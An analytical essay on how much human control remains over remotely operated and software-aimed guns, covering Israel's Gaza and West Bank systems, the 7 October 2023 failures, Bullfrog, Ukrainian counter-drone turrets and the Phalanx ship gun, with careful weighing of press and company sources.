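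Opall-Rome also reported, in a passage Shachtman quotes, that a commanding officer would have to approve each shot until the generals fully trusted their sensors and the 19- and 20-year-old operators had enough training. This implies that the army might later drop the officer's approval. If it had, the gun would still have had a human in the loop, because a person would still have pressed the button, but engagement authority would have passed from the officer to a conscript at a screen.

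According to Defense News, the army ultimately wanted a "truly closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system" whose parts could all work together on one network. Shachtman took "closed-loop" to mean that no human intervention would be required. Engineers do use the term for machines that regulate themselves, but the rest of the sentence is about connecting equipment, and a network can send a picture to an operator quickly and still leave the decision to fire to her. The quotation is good evidence that the army planned to link the sensors and guns, but it only weakly suggests a plan to remove the operator.

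Other outlets made the system sound more automatic as they repeated the story. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first said that sensors "would shoot anything" entering the border strip, then that an operator could authorise the target's destruction. Defense Industry Daily wrote that the guns still needed a human to activate and fire them "for now". Ynet announced the world's first "automated border", with "robotic snipers", but also described operators firing once they had identified a terrorist. JTA, Defense Industry Daily and Shachtman all cite Defense News, so they add little to what Opall-Rome found.

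No published evidence shows that the army ever stopped requiring the operator's approval. Ynet in 2008, The National in 2010 and NPR in 2016 all describe soldiers controlling the guns, and a speaker at the 2016 Red Cross meeting said that the army used Sentry Tech only by remote control. It is less certain whether the army still requires the officer's approval. The National's 2010 article seems to be the latest public description of that requirement, and the army could have changed it since then without changing the towers.

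### Approval when the rules close a whole zone

A senior Israeli official told Defense News in 2007 that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence" and that everyone understood the area to be off limits. By 2010, according to The National, the army was enforcing an unmarked no-man's-land that reached up to 300 metres into Gaza. The army had drawn wide criticism for shooting at civilians who entered it.

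If soldiers may shoot anyone in such a zone, the operator's approval adds little. She can confirm that the shape is a person and that he has crossed a line on the map, but a sensor could do nearly as much. His age, whether he is armed and his reason for crossing would matter only under stricter rules of engagement, or if she or her officer chose to be stricter than the rules.

Haninah Levine, a critic whom Shachtman quotes, compared the Gaza border with the Lebanese border before the war of 2006. In Lebanon, soldiers could fire only if the militant group Hezbollah attacked them, and they regularly ignored alarms from the electronic fence even when they knew that Hezbollah was preparing something. The rules at Gaza were much more aggressive. Levine expected Palestinians to send unarmed civilians towards the fence until soldiers learned to ignore the alarms there too, and concluded that the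 army had to assess each threat individually. On this account, soldiers with similar sensors did nothing on one border and fired on the other because their orders differed.

The best evidence on how operators used their discretion comes from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, whose reporter visited a control room in 2010. According to The National, Haaretz found that no operator had failed to shoot a Palestinian whom the army had classed as "incriminated". Officers may have given permission only in clear cases, so that nobody had grounds to refuse. A 20-year-old operator may also not have felt free to disagree once an officer had used that word. The finding does not cover cases in which an operator decided not to ask for permission or an officer withheld it. Those cases would be the best measure of restraint, but the army has not published them.

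One of the operators, Bar Keren, told Haaretz that it was "very alluring to be the one to do this" but that it wasn't simple to pick up a joystick and kill. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had warned that remote weapons could produce a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Keren made the same comparison, but she doesn't seem to have taken the job lightly. The army arranged the interview, so it is poor evidence of how the whole unit felt.

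NPR's visit offers some evidence of restraint. The lookouts had watched farmers leading donkeys and a family repairing a house. At the fence, a soldier pointed out a farmer on a red tractor and a man beside a motorcycle whom he called a member of Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. Harris mentions no shooting at either man. So in 2016 soldiers were telling people apart and did not treat everyone within sight of the fence as a target. But Harris does not say how far the men were from the fence, and the army was hosting a journalist that day.

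Little is documented about the actual shootings. The National reported that the army had admitted using Sentry Tech to kill at least two Palestinians in December 2009, "several hundred metres inside the fence". That could place them at the edge of the 300-metre zone or beyond it, and the article doesn't describe what they were doing. The army refused to give a total. The National cited an Israeli media estimate of several dozen dead by the middle of 2010. In March 2010, StrategyPage also wrote that dozens had been killed, and called all of them terrorists. Neither outlet provides a list of the dead that would let readers check who was armed.

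During mass protests along the fence in 2018, six Israeli and Palestinian rights groups, including Yesh Din and Al Mezan, petitioned Israel's Supreme Court over the army's rules for opening fire there. The government replied that soldiers could use live fire only as a last resort against a real danger to life or limb, and the judges dismissed the petitions that May. The case was mainly about snipers facing crowds, and the judges did not rule on individual shootings.

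The government's reply describes a much stricter rule than the official's 2007 remark did. Under the stricter rule, an operator would have to check that she could see a danger before asking to fire.

Palestinians told NPR that the limits near the fence cut them off from valuable farmland and, together with the constant surveillance, contributed to the collective punishment of almost two million people. Israel said it needed the limits to stop militants from firing rockets, often from the strip of land the cameras watched. Having a person approve each shot does not resolve this dispute, because the rule that closes the land affects farmers even if nobody fires.

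### How the guns failed on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked the guns, the cameras and the people who operated them. Early in the assault, its drones hit the weapons on the towers and easily disabled them, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, citing Israel's Army Radio. Some guns kept working for a while. A lookout told Rotlevy and colleagues that Captain Shir Eilat, who commanded the lookouts at Nahal Oz, killed several attackers with Roeh-Yoreh before it stopped working altogether.

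The army's published inquiries give more detail about two places. One is Netiv HaAsara, a village a few hundred metres from Gaza, where an operator killed a "double-digit number" of attackers who were trying to storm it, according to Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. The sector had four remote-controlled heavy machine guns but only one working control station, so the operator could fire only one gun at a time and had to choose which.

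This is also the best evidence that the guns had no automatic mode ready for use. Dozens of armed men were attacking the border, so the army had a strong reason to let the idle guns fire automatically if they could.

The equipment let soldiers shoot without standing at the fence, but the operators at Nahal Oz were more exposed because the army had put them 850 metres from it, where attackers could reach them on foot. Hamas had diagrams of the base that showed its shelters, generators and security cameras, and knew the location of the command post. Shoval (2025), in *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate*, reported from the inquiry that the army had protected the control room against rockets and mortar shells but had made no changes to protect it against a ground raid.

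A lookout reported the first attackers at 6.31. By 7.09 gunmen were at the entrance to the command post and the lookouts had begun the procedure for abandoning their positions. A former lookout told Rotlevy and colleagues that soldiers were supposed to break their screens and hide, so that the attackers would find no intelligence. From that point no one in the room could have operated a gun even if every tower had been intact, so the lookouts had at most 38 minutes in which to use the guns.

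The attackers failed for hours to get into the inner room, and the command post burned at about midday. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes 22 soldiers sheltering there, most of whom died from the fire or smoke. Shoval says 15 people died in the command post.

Neither Shoval's article nor Ynet's minute-by-minute timeline mentions the remote-controlled guns, so it is not publicly known when the guns at Nahal Oz stopped working, or whether the cause was a drone, a lost power supply or a broken cable. The passage from *Jane's* says the system was designed so that neighbouring guns could cover for one that broke down. But it also describes a single centre controlling up to 15 guns, so the loss of one control room can disable all the guns it controls.

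An automatic mode would have solved only part of the problem, because a gun wrecked by a drone could not have fired in any mode. Where a gun was intact but had no operator, automatic fire might have stopped some of the men crossing the fence early that morning. A few hours later, it could have killed hostages. According to Ynet, helicopter pilots held their fire when they spotted an army Humvee that attackers had stolen from the base, because kidnapped soldiers might be inside.

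More control stations would have carried less risk. A second one at Netiv HaAsara would have brought another gun into use, with a person still choosing the targets. Some bereaved parents wanted the army to move the control rooms away from the border, but several officers objected that lookouts would then lose contact with the battalions and knowledge of the ground. A reserve station further back that took over only when the front room fell would meet much of that objection. The guns would need a second link that did not run through the base.

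### The West Bank and the guns inside Gaza

In 2024 the army planned to install dozens of Roeh-Yoreh systems in the West Bank, according to an Army Radio report cited by Middle East Eye. Reconnaissance unit 636 would operate them at the entrances to Israeli settlements and at other key points, starting with those at highest risk. Production had begun. The army had already tried a different remote-controlled gun turret in Hebron, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm that any of the new Roeh-Yoreh systems are in service.

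Middle East Eye's headline calls the West Bank guns "automated weapons", but its article describes a remote-controlled system. The more important change from the Gaza fence is the location. Civilians use West Bank roads and checkpoints every day, just as they use the air bases that the Super aEgis II guards, so an operator would need stricter rules for firing than in a closed zone, and more time to look before firing.

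The army has also put guns inside Gaza, where it controlled about half the territory when a ceasefire began in October 2025. By the following summer it held nearly 70 per cent, according to NPR (2026). In June 2026 the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted cranes with mounted guns at 23 locations behind the "yellow line", which separates the Israeli-held area from the rest. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* reports that the cranes have cameras and that soldiers operate some of them remotely. The centre said it had documented deaths and injuries in civilian areas caused by fire from the cranes. Unicef, the UN children's agency, said a shot from one of the guns had hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest in her tent.

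*Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) describes all 23 as remotely operated, but it relies on The New Arab's report, which says only that "some" are and is the better guide. It also quotes Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, who wrote that the cranes were about 30 metres tall and fired "randomly and almost continuously" at tents and streets. Nahed said they had killed three people in two days, including a five-year-old girl who was playing near her home.

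If soldiers fired those shots by remote control, a person pressed the button each time. Carroll does not name the maker of the guns or the officers who authorise their use, and his article includes no reply from the army.

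## Gun turrets aimed by software and fired by a person

The soldiers who operate Roeh-Yoreh, Israel's guns on the Gaza fence, track a target themselves and fire with a joystick. In some newer turrets, software tracks the target and aims the gun, and often finds the target too, while a person approves the shot. The Israeli army has put such turrets above Palestinian streets, and American and Ukrainian engineers have built others to shoot down drones.

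### How a computer aims and times a shot

Smart Shooter, a private company in northern Israel, makes a computerised rifle sight and uses the same technology in remote weapon stations. Its brochure for one of these stations, *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), summarises the process as "Lock / Track / Shoot".

The operator marks a target on a video screen. The software then finds the target in each new frame, while motors keep the barrel pointing towards it. The computer uses the target's distance and movement to predict where it will be when a bullet arrives. A rifle bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres. Someone walking across the line of fire moves more than half a metre in that time, so a gun aimed at their current position would probably miss.

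The operator then gives the command to fire, but the computer may delay the shot until a hit is likely. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Smart Shooter's turret fires only after algorithms have assessed factors including wind speed, distance and velocity. Who Profits, an Israeli research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, writes that a processor in the company's rifle sight "selects the moment to fire".

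With an ordinary rifle, a soldier chooses both the target and the moment with one squeeze of the trigger. With assisted fire control, the operator chooses the target and the computer calculates the moment. This takes little judgement away from the operator, because the timing is mostly a matter of physics. But the reason for shooting can disappear during even a short wait. A man about to throw a firebomb may put it down, and a calculation of wind and distance would not account for that. The operator could cancel the shot by letting go if the trigger has to stay pressed until the gun fires, but not if a single press commits the gun. Public descriptions of Smart Shooter's turrets don't explain which of these applies.

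Software can also take over part of the choice of target. Smart Shooter's brochure lists "automatic scanning and target detection" among the station's features. Scott Thompson, the head of the company's American operations, said in Shephard's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations* that connecting a radar widens the field of view and gives the operator "target assistance from the AI machine". The operator then starts from objects the software has already picked out instead of having to search the whole scene.

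### Smart Shooter's turrets in the West Bank

In September 2022, Haaretz reported that the Israeli army had installed a Smart Shooter turret over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where protesters and soldiers had often clashed. AURDIP, a French association of academics, reposted the article as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, which soldiers use to hurt people rather than kill them. The army called the turret a pilot, said it would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during that stage, and ruled out live ammunition.

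By early October, two turrets also stood on a guard tower above Al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank. Witnesses told the Associated Press that the turrets fired tear gas as well as sponge-tipped bullets, and the army named both as examples of the "nonlethal" weapons it was testing. The limit announced in September therefore either never applied to Al-Aroub or didn't last.

The army said the turrets were under remote control throughout. Soldiers inside a guard tower selected targets and pressed a button to fire. Israel National News wrote that the soldiers controlling the Hebron turret were "off-site". A soldier in a tower beside the street may be able to look out of a window and hear the crowd, while one further away depends on the equipment.

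Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that a person chose the target and the type of ammunition, and "always" decided whether the target was legitimate. She said soldiers could follow individuals in a crowd and lock the turret on to a particular part of the body. The army argued that this let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" areas and avoid hitting bystanders. It also said the system made soldiers' actions easier to supervise.

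Residents of Al-Aroub said the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the hillside in gas. Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said people knew not to open a window or a door. Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, said there were clashes almost every night in which the gun fired gas up and down the hill, "even faster than the soldiers".

The army's argument about accuracy is reasonable for sponge-tipped bullets, which have to hit somebody to have an effect. It hardly applies to tear gas, which drifts into the homes of people the operator did not select. Even for bullets, accuracy helps only if the operator has chosen the right person and has a good reason to shoot. Yole Group, reposting a 2022 article, notes that sponge-tipped bullets have caused permanent injuries, including the loss of eyes.

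The critics were more concerned about the people the turret could be used against. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, said that hundreds of people passed the turret and a failure could affect many of them. He also feared that someone might hack or misuse it without being held to account, and objected to the army trying out a company's product on Palestinians. Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem said that Israel was using technology to control civilians. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch saw a move towards "digital dehumanization". These objections apply even if a person chooses the targets, so Mor's assurance about a man in the loop doesn't address them.

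Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, thought automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better. But without international rules, he expected armies to give such systems deadly force sooner or later. That would be a small step from Smart Shooter's existing products. The SMASH Hopper in its brochure carries an ordinary 5.56- or 7.62-millimetre rifle and is light enough for a tripod.

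The brochure also lists a "dual-mode target engagement cycle: Automatic & Manual". "Automatic" might mean that the computer times a shot the operator has approved, as the company's rifle sight does, or that the gun can fire without approval. The brochure is weak evidence about the West Bank because it is two years newer than the Hebron turret and, according to the article that Yole Group reposted, the company's website did not advertise that turret among its models. No public evidence shows that the turrets in Hebron or Al-Aroub ever fired without a soldier's command.

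On the four questions, these turrets do fairly well on time, because a soldier protected by a tower's walls can usually wait before firing at someone with a stone, and can see on the screen what that person is doing. Much less is public about who sets the turrets. The army has not published who may authorise fire, whether soldiers must give a warning, or when they may switch from bullets to gas. The residents complain about these same matters.

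It is uncertain whether the turrets are still in use. In May 2026, Who Profits' database entry on Smart Shooter described them in the present tense and listed a third site, a watchtower overlooking Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem. But the latest date it gave for any of the turrets was September 2022, and no later public report seems to contain a dated sighting. The entry also called them "AI-controlled machine guns", which doesn't fit the gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets it listed. The army may well have kept the turrets, but it could also have ended the pilot without announcing it.

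### Bullfrog

Bullfrog is a robotic mount for machine guns made by Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas. Two former US Navy engineers, Steven Simoni and Luke Allen, founded the company. The basic version of the mount weighs about 300 pounds and carries the M240, a standard 7.62-millimetre machine gun that fires 850 rounds a minute. The company says Bullfrog has an effective range of 800 metres and a pointing accuracy better than one minute of angle, or about 23 centimetres at that distance. A much less accurate mount would often miss a small drone.

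In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog for L-MADIS, an air defence system carried on two small all-terrain vehicles, one for command and one with electronic equipment against drones. The gun is for drones that jamming fails to stop, such as those that fly without a radio link. According to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026), the contract is a prototype agreement initially worth about $6.2 million. The Marines are therefore paying to fit the gun to their vehicles and test it, and have not yet ordered it in quantity.

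In its press release about the deal, Allen Control Systems also called Bullfrog "already deployed with the U.S. Army and Navy". *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Military Times, 2026) reports this as fact, but Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* attributes it to the company. "Deployed" could mean a few guns on trial. The Army's known plans were still at the testing stage. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reported in December 2025 that a $1.5 million contract would put the turret on at least two combat vehicles, and that soldiers would test it with live fire in October 2026.

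The company also has a contract covering boats for American special operations forces, according to C-UAS Hub's *ACS wins US contract for AI weapon system*. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* reports another contract with the armed forces of both countries for an undisclosed number of turrets. Both countries have also been involved with the Super aEgis II.

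Accounts of how much Bullfrog can do without a person vary with the audience. After trials in Indiana in 2024, Allen Control Systems advertised it as the only American counter-drone system that could carry out the whole sequence from detection to destruction "autonomously", according to Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system*. The following March, Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune, in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, that a person pressed a button to shoot. The company told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automated only the aiming and humans remained in full control.

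Trade reporters describe the human's role differently. Sengupta calls the turret "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* mentions autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says a human authorises every engagement, which would put the human in the loop. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same setting unless "autonomous" in the second covers only searching and tracking.

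The company made its most specific statement in 2026, after its promotional footage had shown the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. It told The Register, in a reply that TechSpot reprinted, that Bullfrog could identify and target people but could not engage them without human oversight. It credited this limit to "robust software protections". Together with the 2024 advertisement, the wording suggests that the gun can physically complete an engagement by itself and that software prevents it from doing so. The company could presumably change that software. The reply is less clear about drones than about people, and "oversight" could mean either approving each shot or watching and being ready to stop the gun.

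A fully automatic setting for use against drones probably exists or has existed, though nobody has published a manual that would prove it. No public evidence shows that the US armed forces have used such a setting.

The question would become more serious if Bullfrog guarded a fence. David Jeans of Reuters wrote in 2025 that the company was selling the turret for around $350,000 and that it could serve as a stationary sentry on the border between the United States and Mexico, or around military bases. Most of what approaches a border fence is on foot, but the evidence that Bullfrog works comes from tests against drones. Jeans describes a demonstration for the Army and investors at which the gun set one drone on fire but later jammed while others flew towards it.

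### Sky Sentinel and the Ukrainian turret in service

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, built mainly to shoot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. It takes data from a radar, finds the drone, predicts its path and aims. Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, puts the price at about $150,000 and estimates that a city would need 10 to 30 turrets. The engineers told him that one of their hardest problems was mechanical slack. If a part ten centimetres from the pivot can shift by one millimetre, the aim moves by ten metres at one kilometre, however good the software is.

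Kabachynskyi writes that the turret detects, tracks, calculates and fires, "All on its own". DroneXL (2025) describes it as detecting, tracking and automatically aiming with "minimal human involvement", which leaves open who fires. Kabachynskyi was writing for UNITED24 Media, which belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative that raised money for the turret, so he had reason to make it sound impressive. He first explains "itself" by giving the example that no soldier has to aim by hand. He may be right about what the turret can do, but neither article establishes whether its crews must approve each shot.

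The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a summary of a US Army paper, also describes the turret as able to "autonomously detect, track, and engage" drones. It warns that the turret has a short range and struggles in bad weather, and recommends that the Army adopt similar weapons. But it reports no American test of the turret and gives the same price as Kabachynskyi, so the paper may rely on the same publicity.

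Sky Sentinel's combat record is small. Kabachynskyi credits one prototype with shooting down four Shaheds, while DroneXL cites an officer who told Business Insider that the system had shot down at least six drones. The team wanted to build dozens of turrets a month, but there is no public count of how many it has delivered. Sky Sentinel has clearly seen combat as a prototype, but it is harder to tell whether it is in regular service.

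There is better evidence that a smaller Ukrainian turret, Khyzhak ("Predator"), is in service. In May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defense announced in *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* that it was in use in key sectors of the front. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered Khyzhak turret to counter fiber-optic drones on front line* gives its name. Khyzhak shoots at small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, including those that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed. The software detects and tracks the drone and calculates its path, and the operator confirms with one button press. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* and Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister shows AI turret used in combat to intercept drones* give the same account, but all four rely on the same official announcement.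 None mentions a fully automatic setting.

Ukrainian officials present the single press as an advantage because it saves time, which is a fair point when a drone is about to hit a trench. But they are also praising the system for how little the operator has to do.

### Whether one press is a decision

TechSpot argued in 2026 that the final press "means little" when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. The operator makes one decision, perhaps under pressure, and bases it largely on what the software has shown. The makers answer that the gun does not fire without a person's agreement, so the operator can always decline. Both can be true, because being able to decline is of little use if the operator has no reason to do so.

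A sharp picture may show the operator that an object Bullfrog has labelled a drone is really a bird. If the picture is blurred, the operator needs information from outside the system, such as a radio message that a friendly drone is returning.

An operator who sees only the targets that the software proposes can reject a wrong one, but can't spot a drone that the software mistook for a bird. An operator who can also search the sky with a separate camera has more control, even though both press the same button to fire.

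Kabachynskyi writes that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city "automatically becomes a target" for Sky Sentinel, and that the software can tell a Shahed from a bird. But Ukraine also defends its cities with interceptor drones and aircraft. Unless the turret receives reliable information about where these are, somebody has to keep them out of its line of fire. A machine gun's bullets also travel for kilometres if they miss, so a person who knows what lies beyond the drone can have a good reason to refuse to fire even when the software has identified it correctly.

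A drone's speed limits how long the operator has to decide whether to fire. A drone flying straight at the gun at 200 kilometres an hour crosses Bullfrog's 800-metre range in about 14 seconds. At 400 kilometres an hour it takes about seven. The operator may have longer if the sensors detect the drone further away, but less if several arrive at once. If seven arrived together at the lower speed, the operator would have about two seconds for each, including the time the gun needs to aim and fire. Navies let Phalanx, an older gun mounted on ships, fire on its own because of the same time pressure.

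The consequences of refusing to fire also differ. An operator in Al-Aroub who decides not to fire a sponge-tipped bullet usually loses very little. One who refuses to shoot at a real attack drone may die. Sensible operators will therefore approve most of what a good system proposes, so a low refusal rate would not prove that they had stopped thinking.

No public record shows how often operators of the West Bank turrets, Bullfrog or the two Ukrainian guns have refused to fire. Makers and ministries publish prices and the numbers of drones destroyed and units equipped. Defense and Munitions carried a company announcement that all seven drones within range were destroyed at an Army exercise in 2025, and that more than 40 soldiers were trained in under 30 minutes. Half an hour is probably enough to learn the controls, but it is unlikely to be enough to learn when the software goes wrong. Soldiers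 who find the controls easy may, however, have more attention to spare for the target.

The closest evidence comes from Roeh-Yoreh, where Haaretz found no operator who had failed to shoot a person the army had called "incriminated". An officer made that judgement, so the case is only loosely comparable to one where a computer makes it, but the finding is not encouraging.

An army could test in peacetime whether requiring a person's approval prevents mistaken shots. In a trial, it could mix birds, friendly drones and false tracks among the real targets and record what the operators approved and how long they took. If they refused most of the false targets and few of the real ones, the approval step would be preventing some mistaken shots. If they approved both at the same rate, it would only be adding a delay. The live-fire testing that the US Army planned for October 2026 would have been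 a good opportunity, but the published plans cover fitting the turret to vehicles and shooting down drones, and do not mention counting refusals.

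## Phalanx: a ship's gun that can fire on its own

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It has a mode in which nobody has to approve each shot, and the US Navy says so openly, whereas the makers of newer turrets such as Bullfrog usually stress that a person approves every one. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the Navy's research centre at Dahlgren, Kunstmann (2025) describes such guns as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

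The Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973. Two years later it put another on the hulk of an old destroyer and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. The gun destroyed them all before they hit, according to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval guns. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and by 2007 about 900 were in use in 22 navies.

### From search radar to corrected fire

The gun, its two radars and its computer share a single mounting. Sailors nicknamed Phalanx R2-D2 because of its tall white dome. The ship supplies electricity and cooling water, but Phalanx can find and shoot at a target without using the ship's other radars.

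The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship and filters out echoes from stationary objects, such as islands. When the computer classifies a moving object as a threat, the mount turns towards it and the tracking radar takes over. This radar finds the object's exact direction by comparing the echo's strength in different parts of the beam. It measures the object's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency caused by the object's movement.

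The computer then predicts where the missile will be when the bullets arrive. The bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second, so they need well over a second to travel 1,500 metres. At that distance, an aiming error of a thousandth of a radian (about a twentieth of a degree) puts them 1.5 metres off target, and an anti-ship missile may be only a third of a metre across.

Phalanx corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. The tracking radar follows both the incoming missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer measures the gap between them and moves the barrel to close it. The Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls this a "closed-loop fire control system". A machine-gunner does the same thing more slowly when he watches his tracer rounds and adjusts his aim.

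In Phalanx, "closed-loop" refers only to aiming. The gun corrects its aim the same way whether a computer or a sailor gave the order to fire, and the correction does not show whether the target was the right one.

The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100. At the higher rate, a 60-round burst lasts 0.8 seconds and the magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds. The computer also assesses whether the gun has destroyed the target, and then stops firing or turns to the next one.

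### What the computer counts as a threat

The computer treats an object as a threat if it is approaching, on course to hit the ship and within set speed limits. A gull is too slow, and an airliner at cruising height is fast enough but not on course to hit the ship. A missile heading for a different ship is also excluded because of its course, so Phalanx mainly protects the ship that carries it.

However, a friendly fighter flying low and fast towards the ship could pass all three tests, because they measure motion and a friendly jet can move in much the same way as a hostile one. A computer that classified that aircraft as a threat would be working as designed, since the U.S. Navy lists high-speed aircraft among the targets that Phalanx engages automatically.

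An IFF radio query could help tell them apart, but close-in weapon systems commonly cannot send one. Warships normally have IFF equipment on their main radars, so someone aboard may know that an approaching aircraft has answered a query. If Phalanx is working as a stand-alone gun, that person has to tell whoever controls it.

The speed limits do not appear to be public. A low minimum speed would let the gun engage slow missiles and drones, but it would also bring helicopters and light aircraft within the criteria.

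### Automatic, manual and surface modes

In automatic mode, the computer decides what is a threat, fires at it and judges the result, while an operator on the loop can override it and break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer still finds and tracks the target and judges whether it is a threat, but it only recommends firing. An operator in the loop has to fire the gun. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a US Navy training text, gives the same two modes for use against air targets.

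Publicity for the gun tends to leave out the manual mode. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the manufacturer, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, advertises "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. The U.S. Navy's fact file uses almost the same sentence, so one probably copied the other. By contrast, Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the gun as firing "either autonomously or under manual command".

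The evidence that Phalanx has an automatic mode is far better than the evidence that South Korea's SGR-A1 has one, because Phalanx's principal user describes the mode in its own training material. There is much less evidence of how often crews use it. Watts wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary committee, that the Royal Navy's Phalanx can engage missiles without immediate human supervision once it is in automatic mode. He also warned that researchers who rely on open sources generally can't verify an operator's role in authorising a strike.

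Manual mode may give the operator less control than its name suggests. The computer has already picked the target and classified it as a threat, and the operator has seconds to agree. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argued that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve a system's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". It added that automation can improve judgement if it frees the operator to follow the wider situation.

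Both points apply to Phalanx, where a sailor who has been following the ship's radio traffic may know that a helicopter is due back.

The gun's third main use is against boats. Block 1B, a version that reached its first operational ship in 2000, added a thermal camera so that Phalanx could engage small craft, helicopters and drones. A speedboat carrying explosives and one carrying tourists may approach at the same speed and on the same course, so the motion tests are of little use against boats and a person has to look at the thermal image.

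The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists the new camera and its tracker as "man-in-the-loop". The operator identifies the boat on a screen, and the tracker then keeps the gun pointing at it, much as Smart Shooter's turrets do with a person. The council's description is only a few words in a list, and later software may work differently. A boat at 40 knots, about 20 metres a second, takes three minutes to cover 3,600 metres, so the operator has time to look.

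### Who sets the gun and who can stop it

On an American warship, the captain holds engagement authority and usually delegates some of it to a tactical action officer. This officer directs the ship's weapons from the combat information centre, where the crew combines data from the ship's sensors. Phalanx has two control panels, a local one for the mount and one in the combat information centre, so the officer can tell the sailor at the second panel in person to change mode or hold fire.

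NavWeaps reports that early mounts had a crew of three, while later ones may have only one person at a monitoring station. If that sailor sees a mistake, the override is within reach, and using it would be quicker than asking for an order, but the sailor might not be authorised to use it without one. Training texts explain what the modes do, but captains decide who may select them and set this out in battle orders, which navies generally keep secret. The public evidence therefore shows where the controls are and who commands the room, but it doesn't establish who may switch Phalanx to automatic.

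On some ships, the crew can control the gun through a computer network. FAS describes an upgrade called Baseline 2C that lets the ship's command system control the gun's sensors, "mode employment, and doctrine". "Doctrine" probably means rules that the crew enters beforehand, such as which tracks to engage and when. Those rules then apply to Phalanx and perhaps to several other weapons. Central control could prevent mistakes, because the command system may hold identification data that the gun lacks. It also means that the sailor at the panel may be supervising settings that somebody else chose.

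The crew's most important choice is the gun's mode, and they have to make it before they know what is coming. Near a hostile coast, a crew that hasn't set the gun to automatic may not be able to switch in time, as happened when Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in 1987. But leaving it in automatic risks shooting down any friendly aircraft flying nearby. Manual mode makes sense when helicopters are coming and going and nobody expects an attack, while automatic makes most sense when the crew expects missiles and knows that no friendly aircraft are nearby.

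A breakdown can leave the crew unable to choose whether the gun fires. NavWeaps cites Navy readiness data from 1997 to 1999 in which the gun's availability was between 72 and 81 per cent. It attributes the figures to Block 1B, but that version was only just entering trials by then, so they are probably for older guns.

### How long a person has to refuse

According to NavWeaps, a Block 1 gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres, with a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. The table shows roughly how much time the gun has, based on how long a missile flying straight at the ship would take to arrive from each distance at a little below the speed of sound and at about twice the speed of sound.

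| Distance from the ship | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 m (gun ranks the threats) | 30 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 3,600 m (gun engages) | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1,490 m (maximum effective range) | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

The operator has less time to refuse than the top row suggests, because the gun opens fire well before the missile arrives. About 18 seconds pass between the ranking and the first shot against the slower missile, and about 8 against the faster one.

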